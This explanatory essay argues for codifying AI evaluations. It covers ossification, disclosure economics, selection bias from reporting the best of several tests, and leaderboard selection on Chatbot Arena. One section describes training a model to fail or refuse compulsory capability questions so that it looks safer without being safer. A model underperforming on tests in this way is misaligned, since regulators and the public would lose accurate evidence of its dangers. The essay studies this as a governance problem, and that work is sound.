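# The case for codified AI evaluations over developer-chosen ones

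## What it means to codify an AI evaluation, and why some expect harm from it

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, to gather evidence about its risks. Companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run these tests to learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or act outside its developer's control. They publish the results with the model in a system card (also called a model card or model report). Many also publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

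In a developer-chosen evaluation, the developer decides what to test, how to test it and what to tell the public. Most evaluations are of this kind, though government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also test leading models and publish what they find. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI still rest "entirely" on tests that companies produce or on assessors that companies select.

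An AI evaluation is codified when a law, standard or shared rulebook fixes some part of the test, so that the developer cannot change that part unilaterally. The main worry is ossification, where a codified method stays in use after better ones exist or after it has stopped measuring what matters.

### One test and its protocol

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model can help a person with no laboratory training grow a virus in cell culture. It can give the model written questions about the procedure and compare the answers with an expert's key. This is less expensive than an uplift study, in which the developer recruits volunteers, gives half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and counts how many in each group succeed in the lab. The difference between the groups is the uplift. The two methods can give different results, because a model may answer every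 written question correctly and still fail to help a novice who has misread the temperature on the incubator.

Whoever chooses an evaluation must also settle its protocol, which is everything that fixes how it is run: tasks, prompts, tools, number of attempts, scoring and model version. For example, the developer might test the finished product, which refuses many questions about viruses, or a version without the refusals. The protocol also determines whether the model can search the scientific literature, and whether biologists or another AI model grade the answers. Many of these choices are part of elicitation, a tester's effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, further training or repeated attempts.

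Two testers can accurately report very different scores for the same model. If a model gives a usable answer one time in five, a tester who allows one attempt per question reports about 20%. A tester who allows ten independent attempts and counts a question as solved if any of them works reports 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) collects real cases of this kind. Prompting, further training and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) can each change a result substantially, and no agreed protocol governed their use when the paper appeared. In one example, Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but did not account for users removing the safeguards, which they can do cheaply by training the model further. Its score therefore did not describe the version a determined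 misuser would use.

### Five things a rule can fix

"Codify" covers rules of very different tightness. The table runs from the loosest to the tightest, with the virus test as the example.

| What the rule fixes | In the virus test | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| The risks to be tested | The developer must test for biological weapons risk | How to test |
| The form of the report | The developer must state which tests it ran, on which model version, with what results | Which tests to run |
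| The method | The developer must switch refusals off, allow a set number of attempts and include a group without the model | The exact tasks |
| The questions and scoring | The developer must use an agency's tasks and answer key | What to make of the score |
| The pass mark | The developer must not release a model that scores above a set level without extra safeguards | Whether to be stricter |

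Existing texts fall at different points in this range, and some are hard to place. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not specify what that means in practice.

Most official work in 2026 has been on method. A network of institutes from nine countries and the EU finished its first guidance document in July. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the document's topics, which include the settings under which a model generates its answers, the scoring criteria and the elicitation process. The US standards agency, NIST, has also published drafts. One covers automated benchmarks, and another, *Towards Best Practices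 for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers uplift (SI is for "super intelligence") and is open for comment until February 2027. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a third, which sets out a four-stage procedure for organisations to build their own tests instead of using one-size-fits-all ones.

Developers can ignore guidance of this sort, so it codifies an evaluation only weakly, for those who have agreed to follow it. Whether a rule is binding is separate from how much it specifies. Tiedrich (2026) observes in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* that even mature evaluations might be voluntary in one country and compulsory in another.

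Fixed questions and scoring are rarer. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme supplies exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) reported in July in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*.

### Choosing the test and publishing the result

The complaint that developers evaluate their own models is separate from the complaint that they keep the results private, though people often treat the two as one. A remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

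The clearest example is the US executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI. It has national security agencies build a classified test of models' hacking ability and set a classified threshold. Developers who join the voluntary scheme are asked to give the government access to any model past the threshold for up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. The developer does not choose the test, and the public cannot see it or the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors.

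California's frontier AI law, SB 53, takes the opposite approach to the executive order. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while requiring them to disclose the evidence behind it. The public learns more than it does under the executive order, but the companies choose which tests to run.

A publication rule is the natural remedy if bad results are going unpublished. If the tests are too easy, publication helps only to the extent that readers can recognize this, and most can't judge the difficulty of a biology test from a two-page summary.

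### The ossification objection

In its July 2025 proposal *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

By comparison, a formal standard from ISO, the international standards organisation, usually takes 18, 24 or 36 months, according to *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), which draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards. If a good method stays good for six months, a committee that starts with the best one and finishes in 18 months will publish it a year after it became outdated. The revision then follows the same timetable.

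Speeding up the committee and opening it to more people both have drawbacks. ISO has fast-track procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi judge them still slow compared with AI development, and worry that thinner scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the result. Some of their interviewees complained that newcomers reopened questions on which the committee had nearly agreed.

The stronger worry is that an outdated test would mislead officials, not just be useless. A developer might run the compulsory virus test with prompts and tools that were good two years ago. The model scores low, the developer truthfully reports that it has complied, and officials are reassured by a score that better elicitation would have doubled. AISI has found that raising the cap on the computing power an AI agent may use in a test changes its measured ability, so a cap written into a rule could lock in an underestimate.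 A test can also fail through saturation, when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

A compulsory test can also displace other evaluation work. Few people can run a serious biology evaluation, and the weeks they spend on the required version leave them less time for a newer one. Lawyers may advise developers to do only what the rule requires. Paskov and colleagues, who want standards, concede that overly rigid ones could hold back progress in evaluation, and that standards with no means of adapting are "potentially even harmful". They add that benchmarks may become less reliable as their questions leak into new models' training data.

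It is also doubtful that there is much to codify yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft opened for comment in early 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". AISI reported in February that the field had not settled how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. The guidance from the network of institutes, NAAIMES (2026), excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and leaves the special problems of testing AI agents mostly to other documents, though these are the tests closest to how a model would do harm. A legislature acting quickly would therefore tend to require question-and-answer benchmarks, because experts know how to run them, whether or not they are the tests most relevant to the danger.

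Something similar has happened with bias. Researchers developed their methods for systems that classify people, where one can count how many applicants from each group get an interview. Such counts don't capture whether a chatbot's prose is fair. Roberts and Ziosi note that a 2024 ISO document on treating unwanted bias does not specifically address language models, although ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

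Anthropic has a commercial interest in light rules and offered no evidence for its "within months" figure. The figure of 18 to 36 months applies to formal standards bodies, and an agency that keeps its own set of questions might replace them far faster. Roberts and Ziosi studied only fairness, which they warn is not representative of other issues. They still want the traditional bodies to standardise well-established, or "trailing-edge", matters, such as how a company organises its risk management. They would leave "leading-edge" matters, including the details of testing, to nimbler bodies such as the AI safety institutes and the industry consortium MLCommons, whose technical specifications would fill in the general standard. Paskov and colleagues propose a similar remedy, a standing taskforce of independent researchers within the institutions of the EU's AI Act to keep evaluation standards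 current.

The objection also applies much more to some of the five kinds of rule than to others. A list of two hundred questions might be obsolete by next spring, but a duty to test for biological weapons risk will not be. The codified test should be compared with the test the developer would in fact have run and the results it would have chosen to publish, not with the best test it could have run. Singer and colleagues call the general problem an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies and waiting leaves society exposed.

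### Three claims on the other side

The case for codification is best taken as three claims, because any one of them could be true while the others fail.

One benefit of codification is that it reduces selective reporting, in which a developer publishes some tests, settings or results and omits others because of how they came out. If the rule fixes the number of attempts, a developer cannot try several numbers and publish the most reassuring result. Registration can also reduce selective reporting, without requiring a shared test. The developer records a test and its planned analysis before running it, so anyone can later see if it went unreported. Because the developer can still design any test it likes, registration carries little risk of ossification, except perhaps in the registration procedure itself.

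Comparability is more demanding. If one company reports 40% on its virus test and another reports 60% on a different one, we can't tell from those scores which model is more dangerous. The tasks, attempts, safeguards and scoring have to match, or someone has to know how to correct for the differences. AISI says one purpose of the network's guidance is to make evaluations comparable. The details that must match are also the ones that go out of date, so the ossification objection is strongest here. Comparable results can also be wrong about how a model behaves outside the test. Paskov and colleagues therefore distinguish reproducibility, which is getting consistent results under the same conditions, from external validity, which is how well a result predicts behaviour outside the test.

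The remaining claim is that codification sets a minimum that every developer must meet but may exceed. For this purpose, it matters more that the rule is binding than that it is detailed. Voluntary guidance can make the developers that follow it comparable with one another, but it cannot compel a developer that would rather not test at all. The minimum should therefore be judged by its effect on the least careful company. That the best laboratories already exceed it is not an objection, unless meeting it diverts their effort from something better.

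### How positions have moved

Even in 2025, when Anthropic resisted letting a government decide how to test, it supported other rules. In the same proposal where it called rigid standards counterproductive, it asked for a law that would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, and would make it illegal to lie about complying with the framework. It also named risks that the framework would have to cover.

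By June 2026, Anthropic was asking for much more. Its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) would require large developers to test their most capable models for four categories of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development that could worsen the other three. Developers would publish a summary of the results, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months. They would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review of that report and could openly say where it was wrong. To prevent developers from picking the most lenient evaluator, known as "evaluator shopping", a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random. Developers that skipped a required test would face penalties, and Anthropic wants the government to have some way to block or deter dangerous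 releases. *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI progress has become so fast that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient".

Anthropic's new framework changes a lot about who checks the testing but little about how the testing is done. Developers would describe how they evaluate each risk and which standards they relied on, but Anthropic does not prescribe particular tests, a minimum level of elicitation or a passing score. In the government review scheme it sketches, an agency could act on any of four grounds. Three concern procedure: the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations, the evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough, or the evaluator had too little time or access. The fourth is a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe, which is a judgement rather than a numerical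 threshold.

Anthropic also wants the agency to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards, but it seems hard for an agency to establish equivalence if each company measures capability in its own way. Independent evaluators could solve this problem if they shared a protocol, and so could the agency itself. The framework allows that a government might one day run the evaluations, and that rulemaking could keep the guidance up to date.

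In Britain the argument is more about compulsion. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, holds that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. AISI wants to work out better practices with the developers, and thinks these could later inform formal standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Five weeks later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, took a harder line. It says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of independent verification and of safety evidence before release. The committee also insists that regulation must become more flexible to keep pace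 with the technology. The two bodies may differ partly because AISI is not a regulator, and its access to unreleased models depends on the goodwill of the companies that a mandate would bind.

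## Theory: what happens when the tested party picks the test

One respectable argument against a codified test is that AI developers don't even need a disclosure rule. If readers assume that any unpublished result is bad, developers who know this will publish everything. Two economists worked out this argument for ordinary products in 1981.

### Why silence might be enough

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that may each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can print the number on it, print something vague but true, such as "at least three", or print nothing. He cannot lie, because buyers will count the apples later.

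A buyer who sees "at least six" on a box of apples should conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by printing "at least seven". A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing from a vague label and prints the true number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them.

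Economists call this unravelling, and it also happens if buyers start by assuming the best about silent sellers. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates this with student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 show their grades, the rest average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 gains by showing theirs. The students who remain silent then average 2.45, so those above 2.45 show theirs too, and so on down to the lowest grade.

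Grossman concluded that governments have no reason to compel disclosure when it costs nothing. Applied to AI, his reasoning implies that a system card with no biology test would worry readers as much as one with a terrible result, so no developer would leave the test out. But Grossman urged "extreme caution" about extending his conclusion to cases where disclosure is costly.

A downside to publishing is enough by itself to stop the unravelling. Take a test scored from 0 to 100, such as the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, and suppose readers think every score is equally likely. If publishing hurts the developer as much as losing 10 points of reputation, it will hide every score below 20. Readers will then assume that a silent developer scored 10, the average of the hidden scores, while a developer that scored 19 would be left with only 9 after publishing. Publishing biology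 test results could have such a downside, since a detailed report may help competitors or people who would misuse it.

The argument also requires an audience that penalizes a seller for not disclosing. Grossman's seller labels the box with the number of apples because buyers pay more for each extra apple. But a company that buys a coding assistant doesn't pay more for one that would be useless to someone growing a virus. Most of the people who would suffer from a released virus are not the developer's customers, so they can't penalize its silence by paying less.

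Some audiences also interpret silence too generously. According to *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of company earnings forecasts, companies face less pressure to disclose, and disclose less, when share prices do not fully reflect the bad news in their silence. One suggestive case in AI is Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant, launched in February 2023. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises Microsoft for never publishing a report on the assistant's notorious early behaviour. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that developers will be reluctant to publish stress tests that point to weak safeguards. They would have little reason to be reluctant if readers assumed the worst whenever results were missing.

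Smith notes that company managers disclose bad news more often than these theories predict, perhaps to build a reputation for candour or to avoid lawsuits. AI developers have similar motives, so a theory in which they care only about the immediate reaction to a system card will overstate how much they hide.

Grossman's second remedy, for cases where a seller cannot prove quality in advance, was a warranty. A buyer with a full warranty doesn't need to know how likely the product is to break, and a seller who refuses to give one reveals that he expects breakages. A warranty could work for an AI system that loses a customer's files, but not for one that causes a pandemic, because no developer could pay the compensation.

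### When nobody knows whether the developer ran the test

Unravelling has another condition that matters more for AI. Milgrom pointed out that his buyer can verify both each piece of data and the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested dropping this assumption by making the number of pieces of data random and unverifiable, but did not explore the idea.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm the business. In the explanation that later work took up, investors do not know whether a silent manager is hiding information or has none, and the manager cannot prove which.

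The refusal test shows how much this doubt protects a developer. Let p be the chance that the developer never ran the test, and let T be the score below which a developer that did run it stays silent. Readers who see no result are looking at a mixture. Some silent developers ran no test, and their models average 50. Others are hiding a score somewhere between 0 and T, with an average of T/2. At the threshold, publishing and silence must be equally attractive, so T equals the average of the mixture:

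T = [50p + (1 − p)(T/100)(T/2)] / [p + (1 − p)(T/100)]

The solution is T = 100√p / (1 + √p). If there is a 10% chance that the developer never ran the test, it can safely hide any score below 24. The threshold is 9 if the chance is 1%, and 41 if it is 50%.

The readers here know the odds and judge silent developers correctly on average, but they can't tell them apart. They treat a developer whose model was tested and refused 3% of harmful requests the same as one whose untested model would have refused 90%. This is a serious failure for a regulator trying to find the most dangerous model.

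Outside testing can sometimes reveal that a developer has withheld results. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, observed that when investors learn bad news independently, a company may release its own figures to show that matters are not quite so bad, which reveals that it had the figures all along. Similarly, a developer that answered a damaging government test with a milder internal result from three months earlier would reveal that it had been holding that result.

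### Reporting the best of several tests

So far the developer has had one result to publish or hide, but in practice it may have many. Milgrom also covered a version of this case, in which the buyer can take in only a few of the seller's observations. There is then an equilibrium in which the seller always reports the most favourable ones. This case fits AI well because system cards have limited room and their readers have limited patience.

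Suppose a developer runs N tests of the same ability on the same model and reports only the highest score. The tests are equally valid, meaning that each gives the true score plus a random error that averages zero. The errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

The chance that one error is below x standard deviations is Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution. All N errors are below x with probability Φ(x)^N. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, N Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x), where φ is the normal density. The average of the largest error, in standard deviations, is therefore

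m(N) = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx,

with the integral taken over all values of x. This is a special case of the general formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022), and a computer evaluates it easily.

| Tests run, only the best reported | Average bias in standard deviations | Bias if σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 |
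| 8 | 1.42 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 |

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the same bias for a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value and is then disappointed on average. The bias is upward even if the scores don't follow a bell curve, because the highest of eight scores is never lower than the first, and the first is right on average.

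For a dangerous capability, the flattering result is the lowest score. Because the bell curve is symmetric, publishing the lowest score understates the capability by as much as publishing the highest would overstate it. If a model's true score on the virus test is 50, a developer that runs eight tests and publishes the lowest score will report about 43. The developer has falsified nothing, and each of the eight tests would survive an expert's scrutiny. Researchers have found developers making a similar selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, by choosing the best of several private entries.

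Two of the assumptions affect the estimate in opposite directions. Eight tests that share the same questions will also share much of their error, so choosing among them makes less difference. If the correlation between any two errors is r, the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 7.1 points to 5.0. But the assumption that the tests are "equally valid" is generous to the developer. Errors in capability tests tend to be underestimates, because poor elicitation can miss an ability that a model has, but even good elicitation can hardly produce one that it lacks. The average of the eight may therefore already be too low before the developer selects the lowest.

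Readers who knew N and σ could correct the bias by adding 7.1 points. The corrected score would even be more accurate than a single honest test, typically off by about 3 points instead of 5, because the lowest of eight scores varies less than any one of them. The harm comes from not knowing N. If readers assume that every developer ran eight tests, they will also add 7 points to the score of a developer that ran only one, making an honest 50 look like 57. That developer would then have a reason to run eight tests next time.

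### How a fixed test changes effort

A fixed protocol removes the developer's choice of test, but it also changes what people work on. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers an explanation for why many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers who respond strongly to bonuses. Most jobs include several tasks, and a bonus for the one that is easy to measure draws time away from the others. The employer may lose more on those other tasks than it gains on the measured one.

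A compulsory test could distort an AI company's training as well as draw its testers away from newer work. The company could train its model to do badly on the compulsory questions, or to refuse them, without making it much safer on anything else. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) repeats a worry about "safetywashing", in which organisations satisfy formal metrics that do little for safety.

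How much effort shifts depends on the consequences of the score. A developer has some reason to distort a number it must publish, and far more if scoring above a threshold would block its product's release. The Holmstrom–Milgrom argument is therefore strongest against pass marks and weakest against rules on the form of a report. It also assumes that the worker would do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. That is plausible for a developer with a serious safety team, but a company that would otherwise test nothing has no unmeasured work for the rule to displace.

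Effort also depends on how much the regulator announces. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams with speed traps. If the police announce where they are waiting, drivers slow down only there. If the police keep it secret, drivers may slow down everywhere, or they may decide the risk of a fine is too small to slow down for. Whether secrecy works depends on how burdensome it is to comply.

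Suppose a regulator worries about 20 kinds of misuse but can afford to test a developer's safeguards against only 4, and it fines the developer €10 million for each failure. A capable developer can build each safeguard for €1 million. If the regulator keeps its choice secret, neglecting any one kind of misuse brings an expected fine of €2 million, so the developer guards against all 20. If the regulator announces the 4, the developer guards against only those. A less capable developer that needs €5 million for each safeguard builds none under secrecy, because risking the fines is cheaper, but builds 4 if the regulator announces them.

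Announcing the test therefore weakens the incentives of developers that find safety cheap and strengthens the incentives of those that find it expensive. This matches Lazear's conclusion that teachers should tell students who find learning hard exactly what the test requires. It also supports using a fixed test as a minimum for weak companies and adding unannounced tests for strong ones. Keeping the test secret would work for both developers if the regulator could impose a fine above €25 million.

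Eeckhout, Persico and Todd's *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (2005) adds that random bursts of heavy policing can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime. Similarly, an agency with few biologists might do better to examine one developer thoroughly, at an unpredictable time, than all of them lightly.

The speed-trap comparison applies to safeguards, where the regulator wants developers to prepare. It applies poorly to tests of what a model can do, because a developer that knows the questions can train the model to fail them without removing the underlying ability. But the regulator can set out the topic, the number of attempts and the scoring in a public rule and still keep the questions secret.

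### A break-even example

A developer-chosen test has a selection bias, and a fixed test becomes less accurate over time. One can compare the two errors directly, but the numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured either error for a real biology test.

Suppose equally valid protocols differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the developer reports the lowest of eight results. The published score is then about 7 points too low. Suppose also that a fixed test starts out accurate, but its score becomes too low by another half a point each month because elicitation improves and the rule does not allow the improvements. The fixed test is then more accurate than the developer's selected result for about 14 months, and less accurate after that. In general, the break-even time is the selection error, m(N) × σ, divided by the fixed test's monthly loss of accuracy.

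| What changes from the basic case | Break-even time |
|---|---|
| Nothing (N = 8, σ = 5, loss of 0.5 points a month) | 14 months |
| The developer chooses between only 2 tests | 6 months |
| The developer chooses among 20 tests | 19 months |
| Protocols differ by 2 points instead of 5 | 6 months |
| Protocols differ by 10 points | 28 months |
| The errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 10 months |
| The fixed test loses 1 point a month | 7 months |
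| The fixed test loses 2 points a month | 4 months |

The number of tests has a relatively small effect on the break-even time. Going from 8 tests to 20 adds only five months, while doubling the spread between protocols or halving the rate of ageing doubles it.

The speed of the rule-maker matters a great deal. If a committee takes 18 months to publish a method after settling on it, the usual minimum for an ISO standard, the test is 9 points off on its first day. In the basic case, such a standard would never be better than the developer's own selection. An agency that replaced its test every year would be off by at most 6 points, and by 3 on average. Its average error would not reach 7 points unless it waited 28 months between replacements.

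The example is unfair to fixed tests because it assumes that developer-chosen tests never age. A company that reuses last year's biology questions has both errors, and in that case only the difference in ageing should count against the fixed test.

A rule can also become outdated suddenly. One written for chatbots might be accurate for a year and then underestimate the danger by 20 points when developers give their models laboratory software. If the fixed questions leak into training data, models will instead score too high and officials will overestimate the danger. That mistake hurts developers but is less worrying for everyone else.

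### When the ranking survives

A test can get every model's score wrong and still rank the models correctly. If an outdated protocol takes 7 points off every score, models with true scores of 62 and 55 receive 55 and 48, and the gap is unchanged. An official who wants to know which developer needs attention first can still use the results.

Selective reporting can also leave the order intact, but only if every developer selects to the same degree. A developer that publishes the lowest of ten results looks almost 8 points safer than a competitor with an equally dangerous model that ran one test and published the result. Outsiders don't know how many tests each company ran, so they can't tell whether an 8-point gap reflects a difference between the models or in how the companies chose which results to publish.

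The errors shared by all models on a fixed test don't always cancel out when the models are compared. A cap on attempts or computing power lowers the score of a model that keeps improving with extra time more than that of one that stops early, so it can reverse their ranking. When the top models score near the maximum, the gaps between them shrink until small random differences determine which ranks first. And if one developer trains against the test while another doesn't, only the first developer's results are distorted.

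Even an error that is the same for every model is harmful when a decision depends on the score itself. If a law requires extra safeguards above 50, the model with a true score of 55 and a measured score of 48 is wrongly exempted, even though the ranking is correct. An ageing test is therefore safer for comparing developers than for deciding whether a model passes a fixed mark, at least until lawmakers adjust the mark.

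### Compulsory registration as a rival

If the problem is that readers don't know which tests a developer ran, the law could require registration. A developer would still design its own safety tests, but it would have to enter each one in a public register before running it, and later add the result or explain why there is none.

In theory, the register fixes much of this problem. Readers would know N, so they could correct for selection, or average all eight results and be off by less than 2 points. They could no longer mistake a registered test with no result for a test that nobody ran, so Grossman's unravelling could begin again. The register gives readers a way to check that the seller has reported everything, which Milgrom's argument needed but could not justify.

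*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns reviews by outside evaluators hosted by a developer, describes a weaker version in which the evaluators publish the developer's name and the review's purpose and dates, but no findings. Developers might accept this more readily than full publication, and the public would know that a review had taken place. But it would put pressure on a developer only if the developer were free to release the findings and chose not to. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes another weaker version, which would make hiding harder by requiring a developer's model card, usage policy and licence to agree with one another. That might catch a contradiction, but the three documents could agree and still omit the same test.

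Registration has to be compulsory, because under a voluntary scheme developers could still run tests without outsiders knowing. Even a compulsory rule would be hard to enforce. Medicine's registers have had trouble with missing results, even though a clinical trial needs patients, hospitals and months of work. An AI test may need only one engineer and an afternoon, so it would be easier to run without registering it.

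Suppose a developer secretly tries eight protocols, registers the one with the lowest score, and runs it again. If the low score was luck, the second run will on average give that protocol's true score, and the developer will have gained nothing. If the protocol scored low because it allowed too few attempts, it will score low again. Registration can therefore stop a developer from reporting its luckiest run, but not from deliberately choosing a weak design.

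Fixed protocols keep developers from choosing a weak test design. They also make results comparable, which publishing every self-chosen test would not do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that a standard rating system could help readers compare developers, but only if the assessments are similar enough in scope and methods.

A register also gives some developers a reason not to test. Once every test is public, readers know that a company with no results ran no tests, and they will assume its model is about average. A developer that suspects its model would do worse than average is therefore better off not testing. A duty to test removes this option, but it has little effect unless the rule also defines what counts as a test.

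Grossman argued against broad disclosure laws in a footnote, but his reasoning supports fixed protocols. If buyers know which few facts matter, they can ask for them, and a seller who won't answer reveals that he has something to hide. Disclosure laws help mainly when buyers don't know what to ask, as with the hundreds of things that may be wrong with a house. But a duty to disclose everything material leads sellers to disclose so much that buyers can't pick out what matters. A register with 3,000 entries for one model could have the same problem. With a short shared list of tests, the public would know what to ask, and the register could hold everything else.

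### The numbers theory cannot supply

We can tell the direction of the error from all these arguments, but not its size. If the spread is 2 points, the developer has three tests to choose from, and the fixed test loses 1 point a month as it ages, the fixed test becomes worse than the developer's selection in less than two months. With a spread of 10 points, twenty tests and a loss of a quarter of a point a month, it stays better for six years. Both sets of numbers are plausible. Measuring the spread requires running one model through many defensible protocols and comparing the scores. The number of tests behind a published result is in the developer's own records. The monthly loss is the easiest of the three for an outsider to measure, by giving a new model both the old test and a current one.

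## Experiments: how far the choice of protocol moves a score

In 2025, a public dispute arose over developers selecting among their private entries on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard based on users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the practice benefited a handful of large developers, which could withdraw the scores they didn't want. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

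### Picking a winner on Chatbot Arena

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength θᵢ and sets the chance that it beats model j at θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ). The score is 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × ln θ, so a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its comparisons, and one with an 11-point lead 52%.

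Developers could also enter unreleased models under code names. To count these models, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They attributed 27 code names to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the developer with 27 entries then made one model public, which ranked second.

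The researchers also simulated a developer whose variants averaged 1200 points and who published the highest score. In the best-known version of the result, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The revised text gives a much smaller gain, about 50 points from twenty variants, although a summary box still has the old figure. Both gains depend on the assumed spread of the variants' scores. By the formula for the best of N results, a standard deviation of about 65 points gives the first gain, and one of about 27 points gives the second.

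The operators, now called Arena, replied that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily. They put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, from which Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 18 points for the best of 50 identical variants. Their approximation is too high. The exact formula gives 14 points, so the two sides barely disagree when the variants are identical.

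The disagreement is about variants that differ in strength. If their true strengths have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value that Singh and colleagues use as an illustration, luck accounts for only about a tenth of the winner's lead. The rest would remain however many new votes were collected. Arena considers this a benefit, because private testing helps developers find their best model.

That is a fair point if a developer tests twenty variants for safety and releases the one that did best, because the released model is probably safer as a result. But testing one model in twenty ways and publishing the best result does not change the model.

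Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, on the live leaderboard. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different candidates for a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were roughly 20 to 30 points and overlapped in both pairs. Chance alone would separate two identical models by about 12 points on average, so the 17-point gap between the copies is unremarkable, but it shows that luck can decide several places on a crowded leaderboard. With only one pair of each kind, these results are weak evidence of how much developers usually gain.

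The operators soon changed their rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), published that May before the site became Arena, made a score provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The score stayed provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes after its release. The operators also promised to list retired models and release all votes behind the public rankings. Arena now marks the score of any model it first tested anonymously as preliminary, regardless of the number of variants (Arena, 2026).

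Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a strict limit on variants, perhaps three at a time. New votes remove the luck from a winning score, but readers still don't learn how many variants lost.

Every developer on Chatbot Arena faced the same pool of voters and the same scoring formula, but developers could still report selectively by withdrawing results. A codified safety test would therefore need rules on publication as well as method.

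Developers can also train for a shared test. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena contests. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from Arena's users, the versions' win rates against a Llama model were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not improve. Arena objected that the experiment is weak evidence about its live leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a static test scored by an AI judge rather than human votes. But a set of questions fixed by law would be more like ArenaHard than like the live leaderboard.

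### One set of answers, five scorers

Arena measures what users like. Among studies of safety scores, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) most carefully separates one part of the protocol from another. It takes five benchmarks that measure how often a model gives harmful answers and splits each into its prompts and its scorer. The scorer consists of the AI model that judges the answers, its instructions and the threshold for calling an answer unsafe.

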